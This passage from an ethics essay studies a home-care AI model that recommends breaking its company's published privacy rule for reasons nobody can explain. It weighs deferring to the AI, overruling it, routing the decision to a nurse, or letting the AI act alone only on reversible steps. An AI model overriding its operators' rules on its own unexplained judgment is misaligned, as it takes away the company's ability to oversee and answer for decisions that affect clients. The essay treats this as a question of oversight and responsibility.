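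Sparrow goes too far, though, when he claims that nobody can calculate the reliability of a moral adviser. Someone whose advice repeatedly led friends to do things they later saw were cruel has a bad record, however serious his manner. Sparrow's argument is also mainly about people who take advice on their own dilemmas, whereas the father bears the effects of somebody else's decision. He most needs a person who will answer for it. Sparrow's account supports that demand, since it holds the designers or users responsible for whatever the machine does.

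### What to do with an unexplained verdict

Suppose the man has missed two days of his medicine, so the company's published rule still requires silence. The assistant recommends telling his daughter tonight. It gives his privacy less weight in this case, though it rates the danger to him no higher than the nurse does, and nobody can find out why. Asking the assistant for its reason won't settle the matter, because a language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its recommendation.

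The company could *defer* and tell her. If the assistant is right, the man is safer tonight and the company benefits from a moral insight that its staff lack. But he loses his privacy without hearing a reason that he could dispute or use to predict the next disclosure. If the assistant is wrong, the same mistake may recur in every flat before anyone notices. The staff may also get worse at judging such cases if they stop practising. Somebody at the company also has to take responsibility for a disclosure that nobody there can defend. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn that using AI can prevent people from being held responsible, or burden them with responsibility for things they couldn't control.

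The company could *refuse to act on the verdict* and follow its published rule. The man can then predict what will happen, and the company can explain it. But he may collapse while his daughter knows nothing. If the company always refused, it also could not learn from a system that was right before its staff could see why. In 1800, a company with this policy would have overruled a program that refused to return runaway slaves but couldn't explain why.

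*Handing the decision to the nurse* provides someone who can answer for it. But if she relies on her own judgment, the assistant's insight is lost unless she shares it. If she follows the recommendation because the assistant made it, the company has still deferred to the assistant, though her signature makes the decision look like her own. She is most useful when she can do something the assistant can't, such as sitting down with the man and asking what he wants. That takes time and costs money, and the assistant has to recognise which cases to send her. Sparrow notes that some critics doubt machines can be programmed to identify ethical dilemmas.

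The company could also let the assistant *act on unexplained verdicts only when little is at stake and the act can be reversed*. The assistant then couldn't tell the daughter, because it can't take back what it tells her. It could still remind her father again, bring forward the nurse's visit, or ask him whether it may write to her. This limits the damage from a bad verdict, but it helps least in an emergency, when every reversible step uses up time. Small acts also add up. One extra reminder is harmless, but if the assistant sends three a night to 40,000 people, many will switch it off.

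For the man tonight, the company can combine the last two policies. The assistant asks him for permission to write. If he refuses or doesn't answer, the nurse records her own view before seeing the recommendation, then decides. This adds a delay of an hour or two, which seems worthwhile when she and the assistant agree that the danger isn't yet serious enough to break the rule. If nobody is on duty and he doesn't answer, the assistant should follow the rule, because the company couldn't give him a reason for breaking it.

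The next morning, the panel can treat the verdict as a suggestion and look for a reason behind it. It might find that the assistant gives less weight to secrecy when a client has asked his daughter to help with his medicines before. The man could recognise that as a reason, but he could also object that asking for help once doesn't mean giving up his privacy for good. If his objection fails, the company can change its published rule, and the assistant can openly follow the new rule from then on. If the assistant was right, some clients will come to harm while the panel is still looking, and the company should count them when it decides how long the search may take.
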